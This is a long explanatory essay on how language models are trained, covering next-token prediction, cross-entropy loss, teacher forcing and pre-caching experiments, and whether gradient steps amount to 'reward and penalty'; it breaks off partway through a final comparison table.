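# Next-token prediction, reward and penalty: what a language model's training objective says about what the model is

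## How language models are trained, and why training is used to describe them

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built on a large language model. Developers train such a model by running it over an enormous body of writing and adjusting it to give more probability to the token that actually came next. Many people therefore call the model a "next-token predictor". A fuller description adds that training rewards the model for predicting correctly and penalises it for predicting wrongly. Both descriptions define the model by how it was trained. Whether that is sound depends first on what happens in training, and then partly on philosophy and partly on experiment.

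### From text to probabilities

In English, most tokens are roughly whole words. Words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. In their university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) gives a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

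The "8B" stands for eight billion weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. (Strictly these are "parameters", of which weights are one kind, but most people say weights.) The program turns each incoming token into a list of numbers, then combines those lists with the weights through many layers of arithmetic. Out of the last layer comes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A logit can be negative, and the logits need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

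$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$. An earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (January 2026), works this through for the text "So long and thanks for", pretending that the vocabulary has only four words:

| Next word | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
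| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |

The model outputs only probabilities, so a separate procedure has to pick each token. Always picking the most likely token produces dull, repetitive text, and the same text every time. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities can make sentences incoherent, because there are so many rare tokens that one of them gets picked fairly often. A common compromise is to divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, as the last two columns show. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole network again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response. A page of output therefore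 takes hundreds of runs, each of which produces probabilities for a single position.

### Pretraining

At the start, the weights are effectively random and the model's probabilities are useless. Pretraining, the first and largest phase, adjusts the weights using a large amount of text. Llama 3.1 8B was pretrained on about 15.6 trillion tokens and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B on about 36 trillion, according to *Structure Over Scale*. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at every position is the token that comes next.

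At each position, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It computes a loss (minus the logarithm of that probability), which is small when the probability is high. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This update is one gradient step, and pretraining consists of a very long series of them, each computed on a batch of text. The model always gets the real text as its input, even where it would have predicted a different token, a practice known as teacher forcing. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that this lets the computer process every position of a passage in parallel.

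Jurafsky and Martin compare pretraining to a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and hears the right answer after each mistake. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but Shannon's player knows about the game and hears the correction. In pretraining, a separate program, usually called the optimizer, makes the correction by editing the model's weights, as Melanie Mitchell points out in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. The procedure doesn't require the model to represent that it has been corrected.

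Many tokens are trivial to predict, but the training text also includes sentences such as "The square root of 4 is 2", or one that ends with the name of the author of *A Room of One's Own*. To give high probability to the last word of such sentences, across trillions of tokens, a model needs something that functions as arithmetic and literary knowledge.

### From base model to assistant

A model that has only been through pretraining is called a base model, and it is strange to talk to. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to later training, explains that a base model continues what you write instead of answering it.

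In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes testing the base version of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Piper installed it on a laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued this as if it were the opening of a sentence, adding "and the first president ever to resign under fire", and later wrote that this person was elected to Congress in 1887. (Rutherford B. Hayes was president in 1880, and did not resign.) When Piper added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, the model continued that text too, with prose about a Mrs. Taylor and some old documents.

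Some of this happens because the model is weak, as Piper acknowledges; GPT-2 is tiny by present standards. A stronger base model would invent less, but it could still treat the question as a fragment of text to continue. Changing the prompt can fix this without more training. Jurafsky and Martin note that if the prompt is a question followed by "A:", the most likely continuation is an answer, because question-and-answer web pages follow that format. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes a similar method, in which the user's question is preceded by a hidden script where a clever and knowledgeable AI has already answered a few others. The model then continues the script. So a base model can contain the answer and still not give it when asked in the ordinary way.

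Post-training makes the ordinary way work. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers continue training the model on instructions paired with good responses. The loss is the same as before, except that only the response tokens count towards it. Next comes reinforcement, in which the model produces whole responses and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. People or another model can judge the responses by comparing two to the same prompt, or a program can check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Either way, the training signal is a judgement on a response, so training doesn't require existing text whose next token the model has to match.

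People disagree about how much post-training changes the model, partly because they use words differently. Piper credits post-training with almost all the intelligent behaviour that users see, and concludes that today's assistants are not simply next-token predictors. A reader replied under the column that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that nearly all the information was already in the base model. They could both be right, since Piper is talking about behaviour and the reader about stored knowledge, though "almost all" seems too strong when a well-chosen prompt can get some of the same behaviour from a base model. Either way, post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, as Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, so it is wrong to picture it as a thin layer over an untouched predictor.

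### The argument from training

Describing models by their training is practical because the training objective is short and exact, and it is much the same for most major models. The weights would make a poor description, since nobody chose them by hand and a reader can learn nothing from a list of eight billion numbers.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber turn this habit into an explicit argument. They conclude that a language model "is a next token predictor and not just a number cruncher". They are answering a sceptic who suggests that the model may only crunch numbers, since what really happens inside it is linear algebra. They reply that developers give the system a task, which is to predict a hidden word that comes next in a sequence. During training, the system is "rewarded or punished (in a mathematical sense)" according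 to whether it gets the word right. They argue that all the adjusting of weights and multiplying of numbers serves that task.

Describing a language model by its training task is appealing partly because the task picks out what is distinctive about the model, whereas "number cruncher" fits a weather simulation or a payroll program equally well. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that later training can turn the model into something more than a "predictor". But they accept inferring what the model is from its training task and rewards, and that inference needs examining.

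They also explain that the label matters because, if everyone took language models to be just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how such systems could threaten anybody or how to blame them for biased outputs. Much public argument about AI relies on the label in this way.

The paper quotes Shanahan as a clear spokesman for the "just" view. Shanahan asked whether a model that solves unfamiliar reasoning problems must be doing more than "just" next-token prediction, and answered that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". His grounds are different, though the argument sounds the same. He is describing the inputs and outputs of the bare model, apart from the chat program around it. On this account, when someone asks the model who first walked on the Moon, the real question is which words are likely to follow those words in the mass of human writing.

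Shanahan also doesn't think that reinforcement changes much. After training on human ratings, the question becomes which likely words the raters would also approve of. In the same paper, Shanahan imagines training a model from scratch on ratings alone, with an astronomical number of raters who begin by approving the occasional meaningful fragment in a stream of random tokens. Shanahan suggests that this model would end up comparable to a conventional one, and takes this to show that what the final model is like matters more than how it was produced. If so, the "engineering fact" would hold for a model that was never trained to predict a hidden word. Grzankowski and colleagues' argument would not apply to that model, because their premise is the training task.

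Shanahan has since rejected the reductive reading. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he meant nothing metaphysical by "just" and "really" in the earlier paper. He also regrets writing that many tasks that demand intelligence can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now write "cast as".

### Four readings of one sentence

"It is a next-token predictor" can therefore describe how a model was trained or what it outputs, and people also use it to mean two other things.

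Calling a language model a next-token predictor can mean that developers trained it on next-token prediction. This is true of base models by construction. It is also true of assistants, but it leaves out their reinforcement learning.

The claim that a language model predicts the next token can describe the form of its output, since each run of the network ends in probabilities for the next token. This is true of any model that emits tokens one by one, however it was trained. It includes agents, which act by calling other programs, because the model requests a web search or a database query by producing another string of tokens. In this sense, Jurafsky and Martin can write of answering questions and following instructions that "it's all just predicting tokens". After heavy reinforcement, though, "predicting" is a loose word, because the probabilities give the chance that the program will pick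 each token next and need not estimate how any existing text continues.

The loss depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, so describing its task as next-token prediction does not establish what it computes between the incoming text and the logits. The model might consult statistics about how often words follow one another, which is what people often mean when they call it a mere predictor. It might instead carry out the steps of an addition, or keep track of who is where in a story, and then turn the result into probabilities. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies to the argument over Piper's column. He calls it a confusion of levels to treat the process that shaped a system as the steps the system now carries out.

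The last reading is that the model aims to predict the next token. Few people defend this outright, but ordinary explanations can suggest it. Mitchell describes a training step in which the model receives an input with a word missing and "its goal is to predict" that word. This is harmless as a description of the exercise, but taken literally it means that the model is trying to bring about an outcome, and presumably would still be trying to when somebody asks it for a recipe.

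Hardly anyone disputes the readings about a model's training history and the form of its output when they are stated carefully. People disagree about the readings that concern its computation and aims, neither of which follows from the first two without a further premise. In the argument from training, the words "rewarded or punished" make the need for that premise much easier to overlook, because outside mathematics they apply to creatures that want things.

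## What the next-token objective measures

Grzankowski and colleagues describe a system that gets a hidden word either right or wrong. A language model's pretraining loss instead varies with the probability the model gave to the right token.

### Cross-entropy loss

The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.61. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". If the text continues with "all", the loss is 0.82, even though "all" was the model's top choice.

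Averaging over all $T$ tokens of the training text gives the cross-entropy loss:

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it, and $p$ is the model's probability.

Suppose a sentence has reached a point where 70% of writers would go on with "Monday" and 30% with "Tuesday". A model that met this situation many times would have the following average loss, depending on how it divided its probability:

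| Probability of "Monday" | Probability of "Tuesday" | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

In the bottom three rows the model has the same most likely word, so its single best guess would be right equally often. Raising the probability of "Monday" from 0.70 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.35 nats each time "Monday" comes next, but increases it by 3.40 each time "Tuesday" does. If the model gives "Monday" probability $q$, the average loss is $-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives $q=0.7$. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies, so a model that put all its probability on the most likely token would have a very high loss.

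The same holds for any number of continuations. Write $r(x)$ for the true frequency of continuation $x$. The average loss then splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x r(x)\log p(x)\;=\;\underbrace{-\sum_x r(x)\log r(x)}_{\text{entropy of the text}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_x r(x)\log\frac{r(x)}{p(x)}}_{\text{divergence of the model}}$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is in itself. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't depend on the weights, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is zero when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies and positive otherwise. In the example, the entropy is 0.61, and the overconfident model in the last row adds a divergence of 0.78. A model may therefore have a higher loss on poetry than on legal boilerplate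 even if it models poetry just as well.

"True frequency" is an idealisation, though. Almost any passage of a few dozen words occurs only once in the training text, so if $r$ were a simple count, almost every long context would have one continuation with frequency 1, and a model would have to memorise the whole text to reach the exact minimum loss. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, which is too many to memorise. It has to apply what it learns from one passage to others, and developers check whether this works by measuring the loss on text they kept out of training. The relevant frequencies are those of the process that produces text, meaning how often people would write each continuation if they reached the same point many times.

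Next-token loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation, whether or not it is true. If 30% of the people who answer a question make the same error, the model minimizes its loss by giving that error a probability of 0.3. The blog post *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Even a model that had the solution would do better to predict a remark that nobody has solved the problem, because that is what usually follows such words on the internet.

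Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues tested sixteen open models on four sets of reasoning problems. In base models, reasoning that made the model more certain of its answer didn't reliably make the right answer more probable. That link was generally stronger after post-training. Next-token training can teach a model how reasoning leads to answers, but it favors correct answers only to the extent that the training text does.

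### From one token to the whole text

The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the end. This is the chain rule of probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the next-token losses over all positions. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, which add up to 2.41. The whole text has a probability of 0.09, and minus the logarithm of 0.09 is also 2.41.

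Training a model to predict each next token is the same as training it to give high probability to entire documents. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that next-token prediction is only one way to divide that task into steps; a model could equally predict from right to left. But some divisions change the task. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that if a model predicts each token from all the others, on both sides, the losses don't add up to the log-probability of the text.

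A correct next-token probability therefore depends on what could come later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tests models on the words "Someone who handles financial records is". The probability of "an" here is the total probability of every continuation that starts with "an", and most of that total comes from continuations about an accountant. A model that couldn't anticipate "accountant" in any form would tend to give too much probability to "a", the more common article. In the paper's tests of Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, only models with at least 14 billion weights consistently chose the right article.

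Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) work out the general case in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. An energy-based model gives a single score to each complete response. To get the response's probability, it raises $e$ to the power of that score and divides by the total for all possible responses. Lookahead is built in because the model scores only complete responses. But computing the total is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the total has to include every one.

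Blondel and colleagues prove that every energy-based model has an exact next-token equivalent, and the other way round. The next-token model's logits must take this form:

$$q(s,y)=r(s,y)+V(s\oplus y)$$

where $s$ is the text so far, $y$ is a candidate next token, and $r(s,y)$ is what the token itself adds to the score of the response. The last term, $V$, combines the scores of all the ways in which the text could continue once $y$ is in place. (It drops out if $y$ ends the response.) Reinforcement learning has the same equation, under the name of the soft Bellman equation, and $V$ is there the value of having reached a certain state.

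Suppose, for example, that four complete responses are equally good, all others are worthless, and three of the four begin with "Yes" and one with "No". The right probability for "Yes" is then 0.75, and its logit exceeds the logit of "No" by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. This difference comes entirely from $V$, that is, from what can follow each word, since neither word is better in itself.

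Computing $V$ directly would again mean going through all possible continuations. Blondel and colleagues also show that this is unnecessary, because the next-token loss and the corresponding loss for energy-based models have the same minimum. A next-token model that reaches the minimum has the right $V$ built into its logits. They confirmed this with artificial languages small enough for a computer to add up all the responses.

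The proof by Blondel and colleagues concerns the lowest possible loss and assumes that the logits can be any function of the text. They acknowledge that it doesn't address whether a network of a given size can represent the function or whether training will find it. The next-token model's task is hard because its logits must include an estimate of all possible futures, though it sees only the past. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan had argued in 2024 that next-token training is short-sighted and leads to failures of planning. Blondel and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of reaching the objective's minimum rather than to the objective itself. That seems right as a defence of the objective, but finding out whether a particular model looks ahead requires examining that model.

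### Teacher forcing

Teacher forcing, which means giving the model the real text at every position during training, follows directly from the chain rule. Under this rule, the probability of a text is a product in which each factor is the probability of a token given the tokens that actually came before it. If the training program replaced those earlier tokens with the model's own guesses, it would be computing the probability of some other text.

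Under teacher forcing, a model's output at one position has no effect on its input at the next, which always comes from the real text. Pretraining therefore favors a model that predicts the text well and gives it no advantage for steering the text, for example by giving high probability to dull, repetitive continuations that would be easier to predict later.

During generation, however, the model's own tokens do become its input, as *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains. In the comments on Yudkowsky's much-discussed blog post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), one reader describes an argument by the computer scientist Yann LeCun that this undermines long responses. The reader's example is a chess commentary in which ChatGPT writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't make that kind of mistake, so the model is now continuing a text unlike anything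 it was trained on. It carries on as though the mistake were true, which takes the text even further from the training data, until its moves make no sense.

Imperfect probabilities cause this. If a model's next-token probabilities were exactly right, picking tokens from them one at a time would produce whole texts with exactly the right frequencies, by the chain rule. Blondel and colleagues also show that if no logit is off by more than $\varepsilon$ in any context, the divergence over a response of up to $T$ tokens is at most $2T\varepsilon$, so the limit on the total error grows only in proportion to length. But "any context" includes texts that contain the model's own mistakes, and pretraining gives it little practice with those. Reinforcement learning gives it that practice, because the model trains on responses it wrote itself.

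### Preparing for later tokens

The loss at each position depends only on the probability of one token, but training also shapes the computation at that position to help predict later tokens. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute lists of numbers called hidden states at every position. A step called attention lets later positions use these hidden states, so a change in the weights that alters them at the fifth token can alter the loss at every position from there on. The gradient adds up all of these effects. In a passage of 64 tokens, the computation at the first position can affect 64 losses, only one of which concerns the immediate next token.

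Training could therefore favour computation that doesn't help predict the next token but helps predict later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this "pre-caching". They contrast it with a more modest possibility, "breadcrumbs", in which the model computes whatever helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well. For example, working out that a sentence is about cooking helps a model predict both the next word and the one after it.

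To tell the two apart, they trained some networks "myopically". A myopic network can still read its earlier hidden states. But the training program blocks the signal from later losses back to the computation that produced those states, so nothing in training encourages that computation to serve a later position.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparing ahead should help. The network receives a series of random numbers. Usually it only has to repeat the current number, but occasionally it has to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten and give the sum. A small network can easily compute one sine at each step and store it, but computing ten at once is hard. When the sum was required only 1% of the time, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.096 (on a scale adjusted for the rarity of the sums) and myopic training reached 1.10. Always answering zero would give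 a loss of 1.26. The ordinary network learned to compute the sines in advance even though, at that rate, each stored sine had about a 90% chance of never being used.

Human language gave a much smaller difference. Wu and colleagues trained networks of GPT-2's design, with 124 million weights, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens each:

| Network | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
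| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading the ordinary network's hidden states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

A loss of 3.28 corresponds to choosing evenly among about 27 tokens, and 3.40 to about 30. Being able to read earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05 nats in all, and the myopic network achieves 1.93 nats of that reduction, or 94%. So breadcrumbs account for nearly all of the benefit here.

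The network in the third row could use all its computation to predict the next token, because a finished ordinary network supplied the hidden states for all earlier positions. It did only 0.02 better than the ordinary network, which suggests that the ordinary network gives up very little on the next token to help predict later ones.

These networks were small, and the short passages left little later text to prepare for. When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, preparation mattered more in the larger models. This experiment is less clean than the one with GPT-2 because the models had already been through ordinary pretraining. Even the largest Pythia model they used is small by present standards.

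Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap with tiny models trained on simple children's stories (2.53 for ordinary training against 3.29 for myopic). This gap isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.12, because the models and texts differ and because their version of myopic training blocks more of the signal, including the part that would train the network to put its hidden states in a form later positions can use.

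They found that the missing preparation helped models keep track of how far along the story was. It mattered little for grammar, since parts of speech and grammatical roles were about as easy to read off from the myopic models. In a separate artificial task, the network had to note which token came just before each position and use that information later. Myopic models couldn't learn this task at all.

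Rofin and colleagues identify a third way for a model to compute things that don't help it predict the next token. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a computation is useful at one point in a text, the model will tend to carry it out at other points too, even where it doesn't help.

Researchers looking for preparation can, to some extent, read upcoming tokens from a model's hidden states, but not very far ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested a model as it reasoned step by step. For each of the next two tokens, the top five guesses based on the hidden states included the correct one more than half the time. The guesses reached further ahead only on tasks with a very regular pattern. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also reports that the horizon depends on the task and is longer for finding paths than for producing text from an artificial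 grammar.

Being able to read future tokens in this way is poor evidence that a model is preparing for them. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues found that features that mattered mostly for later positions contributed less to such readings than features that served the immediate next token. They take this as strong support for the breadcrumbs explanation of look-ahead. The features with the most effect on later positions tended to concern computer code and other formal text, where an open bracket, for example, matters much further on. A model may therefore be keeping track of such structure rather than guessing a coming word.

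### Predictors and imitators

In a 2023 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that learning from human writing doesn't by itself limit a language model's abilities to those of the people who wrote it.

His simplest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list chose the primes and multiplied them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to find the factors to give high probability to what follows. Factoring 8,633 into 89 × 97 is fairly easy, but factoring a product of many hundreds of digits is so difficult that widely used encryption depends on that difficulty. If the page gave the primes first, the model would only have to multiply them to predict the product, even though, by the chain rule, a perfect predictor would give the page the same probability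 in either order.

Ordinary writing has the same feature in milder forms. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the writer only had to observe. *Next token prediction is a misleading term* gives the example of a detective novel that breaks off just before the detective names the murderer. The novelist chose the murderer, but a reader has to work out who it is from the clues. Yudkowsky adds that people make mistakes without effort, while predicting a particular person's next mistake can take a good deal of insight.

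The product of two primes determines its factors, so when a text gives the product before the factors, the entropy part of the loss on the factors is zero and any loss there is divergence. The lower limit on the loss ignores how much computation a model would need to reach it, which makes it a poor guide to what a model will learn. Readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* raised this objection in several forms. One saw no reason to think that a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, could ever come near perfect prediction.

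The loss is an average over tokens, and very hard tokens are rare. If one token in a million is part of a prime factor and has a loss of 20 nats, a model that learned to factor perfectly would lower its average loss by only 0.00002 nats. Predicting commas slightly better could easily lower it more. A model can therefore reach a low loss without solving any of these hard cases, and we can infer little about which ones it has mastered from their presence in the training text.

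Yudkowsky also wrote that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and one reader called this comparison a type error. Predicting every signal that reaches a human retina would also be a task of unlimited difficulty, and people don't have to do it perfectly to be human. Yudkowsky agreed in reply that the comparison would be false if it meant perfect performance at both tasks, but said he was only answering the claim that imitating human text can't make a system more capable than the text. The argument succeeds on that narrower point, because the loss can keep falling after a model passes human ability. The objective doesn't stop improvement there, though the network, the data or the computing power might.

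The title *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* goes further than that, because it classifies the models themselves. The post's last line repeats that they are predictors and neither imitators nor simulators. Another reader objected that the post argues only that the models' training task is prediction, and hardly addresses what the trained models are.

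## What reward and penalty mean in a gradient step

*Next token prediction is a misleading term* describes each adjustment in pretraining as making the correct answer more probable and the wrong answer less probable. People usually mean something like this when they describe pretraining as reward and penalty, and it is roughly what a single step does. But the loss is a simple enough function of the logits that we can calculate exactly how much a step pushes each token up or down, and the result doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of "reward" or "penalty" very well.

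### The push on each logit

Suppose the token that comes next is $c$. The loss is $-\log p_c$, and writing out the softmax gives

$$-\log p_c=-u_c+\log\sum_j e^{u_j}$$

A small increase in a logit $u_i$ raises the last term at a rate of $e^{u_i}/\sum_j e^{u_j}$, which is just $p_i$. If $i$ is the token that came next, the increase also lowers the first term at a rate of 1. Training moves each logit in the direction that reduces the loss, so the push on it is

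$$\text{push on }u_i=\begin{cases}1-p_i & \text{if } i \text{ came next}\\ -p_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives the same result for all the logits at once.

Take the text "She poured the coffee into a", and pretend that the vocabulary has only four words. The writer went on with "cup". If a step of size 1 could act directly on the logits, it would have this effect:

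| Word | Probability before | Push on the logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.67 |
| mug | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.18 |
| bowl | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.11 |
| shoe | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

The step pushes "mug" down six times as hard as "shoe", although a mug is a good place for coffee. The size of the push depends only on the probability the model gave each wrong word, not on how bad an answer the word was.

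A downward push on "mug" in one passage means only that the writer chose a different word there, and training combines the pushes from many passages. Suppose the model gives "mug" a probability of 0.30. The push on "mug" is +0.70 when the writer chose it and −0.30 when the writer chose something else. If 30% of writers choose "mug", the upward and downward pushes cancel on average, since 0.3 × 0.7 equals 0.7 × 0.3. In general, the average push on a token is its frequency minus its probability, so it is zero when the two match, which is also where the loss is lowest.

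The step also raised the logit of "cup" by half a unit, even though "cup" was already the model's top choice. If the model had given "cup" a probability of 0.99, the step would have raised its logit by only 0.01.

A step can even raise the probability of a wrong token. If the next word had been "shoe", the pushes would be −0.50 for "cup", −0.30 for "mug", −0.15 for "bowl" and +0.95 for "shoe". The probability of "shoe" would rise to 0.16, but that of "bowl" would also rise, from 0.15 to 0.16. The logit for "bowl" would fall, but those for "cup" and "mug" would fall further, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

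Training changes the weights rather than changing the logits directly. The last layer holds a list of numbers for each token and computes the token's logit by multiplying each number by the matching number in the hidden state and adding the results. According to the formula in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, the loss pushes the hidden state towards the list for the correct token and away from the probability-weighted average of all the lists. This can raise the logits of other tokens whose lists resemble that of "cup", and "mug" may well be one of them. The model also uses the same weights for every other text. The table therefore shows the exact direction in which the loss pushes each logit, but its final probabilities are only illustrative.

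### Cross-entropy as a policy gradient

The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, so we can ask whether pretraining is a case of it. A policy gradient method samples an output from the model and changes its probability in proportion to its reward. For a task that ends after a single token, the average change is

$$\sum_a p_a\,r(a)\,\nabla\log p_a$$

where $a$ runs over the vocabulary, $r(a)$ is the reward for token $a$, and $\nabla$ means the gradient with respect to the weights.

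The pretraining step follows $\nabla\log p_c$, which has no reward in it and no sampling. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, nevertheless put it in the same form. Multiplying and dividing by $p_c$ gives

$$\nabla\log p_c=p_c\cdot\frac{1}{p_c}\,\nabla\log p_c=\sum_a p_a\,r(a)\,\nabla\log p_a,\qquad r(a)=\begin{cases}1/p_c & \text{if } a=c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

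Pretraining is therefore equivalent to drawing one token from the model's probabilities, giving a reward of $1/p_c$ if it matches the text and 0 if it doesn't, and averaging over all possible draws. The reward would be 2 for "cup" and 20 for a correct token with a probability of 0.05.

The model draws the correct token with probability $p_c$ and then receives a reward of $1/p_c$, so the average reward is exactly 1 for both a network with random weights and a finished model, and training can't increase it. The derivation works only because each step treats the reward as a fixed number, which the program recalculates before the next step. Although pretraining shares its gradient with a reinforcement learning method, it would be misleading to conclude that a pretrained model has become good at getting this reward.

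*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same $1/p$ factor for fine-tuning on example responses and describes its reinforcement learning interpretation as solely a theoretical lens. *GFT* (2026) calls such fine-tuning a degenerate case of reinforcement learning because only an exact match with the example receives a reward.

On this reading wrong tokens have a reward of 0, so training fails to reward them but doesn't penalise them. However, the zero is arbitrary. Subtract the same number $b$, known as a baseline, from every token's reward. The average change then shifts by $-b$ times

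$$\sum_a p_a\,\nabla\log p_a=\sum_a\nabla p_a=\nabla 1=0$$

which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. For the coffee example, these three schemes therefore produce the same average gradient:

| Baseline | Reward for "cup" | Reward for each other word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 3 | 1 |

In the top row, the program gives the wrong words no reward. With a baseline of 1 it penalises them, and with a baseline of −1 it rewards every word but rewards "cup" more. Nothing about pretraining makes one of these descriptions more correct than the others. Wu, Wang and colleagues say that cross-entropy suppresses wrong tokens only implicitly, because probabilities must add up to 1, whereas reinforcement learning often penalises them explicitly. That is accurate for the zero point they chose, but they could equally have chosen another.

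A baseline of 1 makes the pushes easier to explain. The average reward is then zero, so the push on each logit is the token's probability times its reward. Every wrong token gets the same penalty of −1, but "mug" is pushed down harder than "shoe" because the model would draw it six times as often.

Baselines matter more in actual reinforcement learning, where the program has only a few samples. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) works out the effect of one sampled token, whose reward minus the baseline is $A$. The sampled token's logit gets a push of $(1-p)A$, and every other logit gets $-pA$, where $p$ is the probability of the token whose logit is being pushed. If the model draws "mug", which has a reward of 0, and the baseline is also 0, nothing changes. With a baseline of 1, the step pushes "mug" down by 0.70 and raises "cup" by 0.50, "bowl"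 by 0.15 and "shoe" by 0.05. Over many draws, the average step is the same with either baseline, but a well-chosen baseline makes the individual steps less noisy. Pretraining computes the average over the whole vocabulary exactly, so there is no noise for a baseline to reduce.

Only a shift that is the same for all tokens disappears in this way, so the relative sizes of the rewards affect training even though their signs alone do not. Wu, Wang and colleagues varied the size of the reward for the correct token and also tried giving wrong tokens different rewards, such as −0.1 for those outside the model's 100 most likely tokens. They pretrained models of up to 20 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, and the variants reached similarly low loss but spread their probability differently. Increasing the reward for correct tokens concentrated the probability, and models trained that way later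 did better in reinforcement learning on mathematics.

### Matching and maximising

"The model is rewarded when it predicts correctly" suggests a simpler scheme, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for an incorrect one. The expected update under this scheme differs from the cross-entropy update only in lacking the factor of $1/p$, but that difference changes what training produces.

Return to the text that 70% of writers continue with "Monday" and 30% with "Tuesday". If the model says "Monday" with probability $q$, its average reward under the simple scheme is $0.7q+0.3(1-q)$. A model that matches the frequencies averages 0.58, and one that always says "Monday" averages 0.70. The average push on the logit of "Monday" is $0.4\,q(1-q)$, whereas under cross-entropy it is $0.7-q$:

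| Probability of "Monday" | Push under cross-entropy | Push under a plain reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0 | +0.08 |
| 0.90 | −0.20 | +0.04 |
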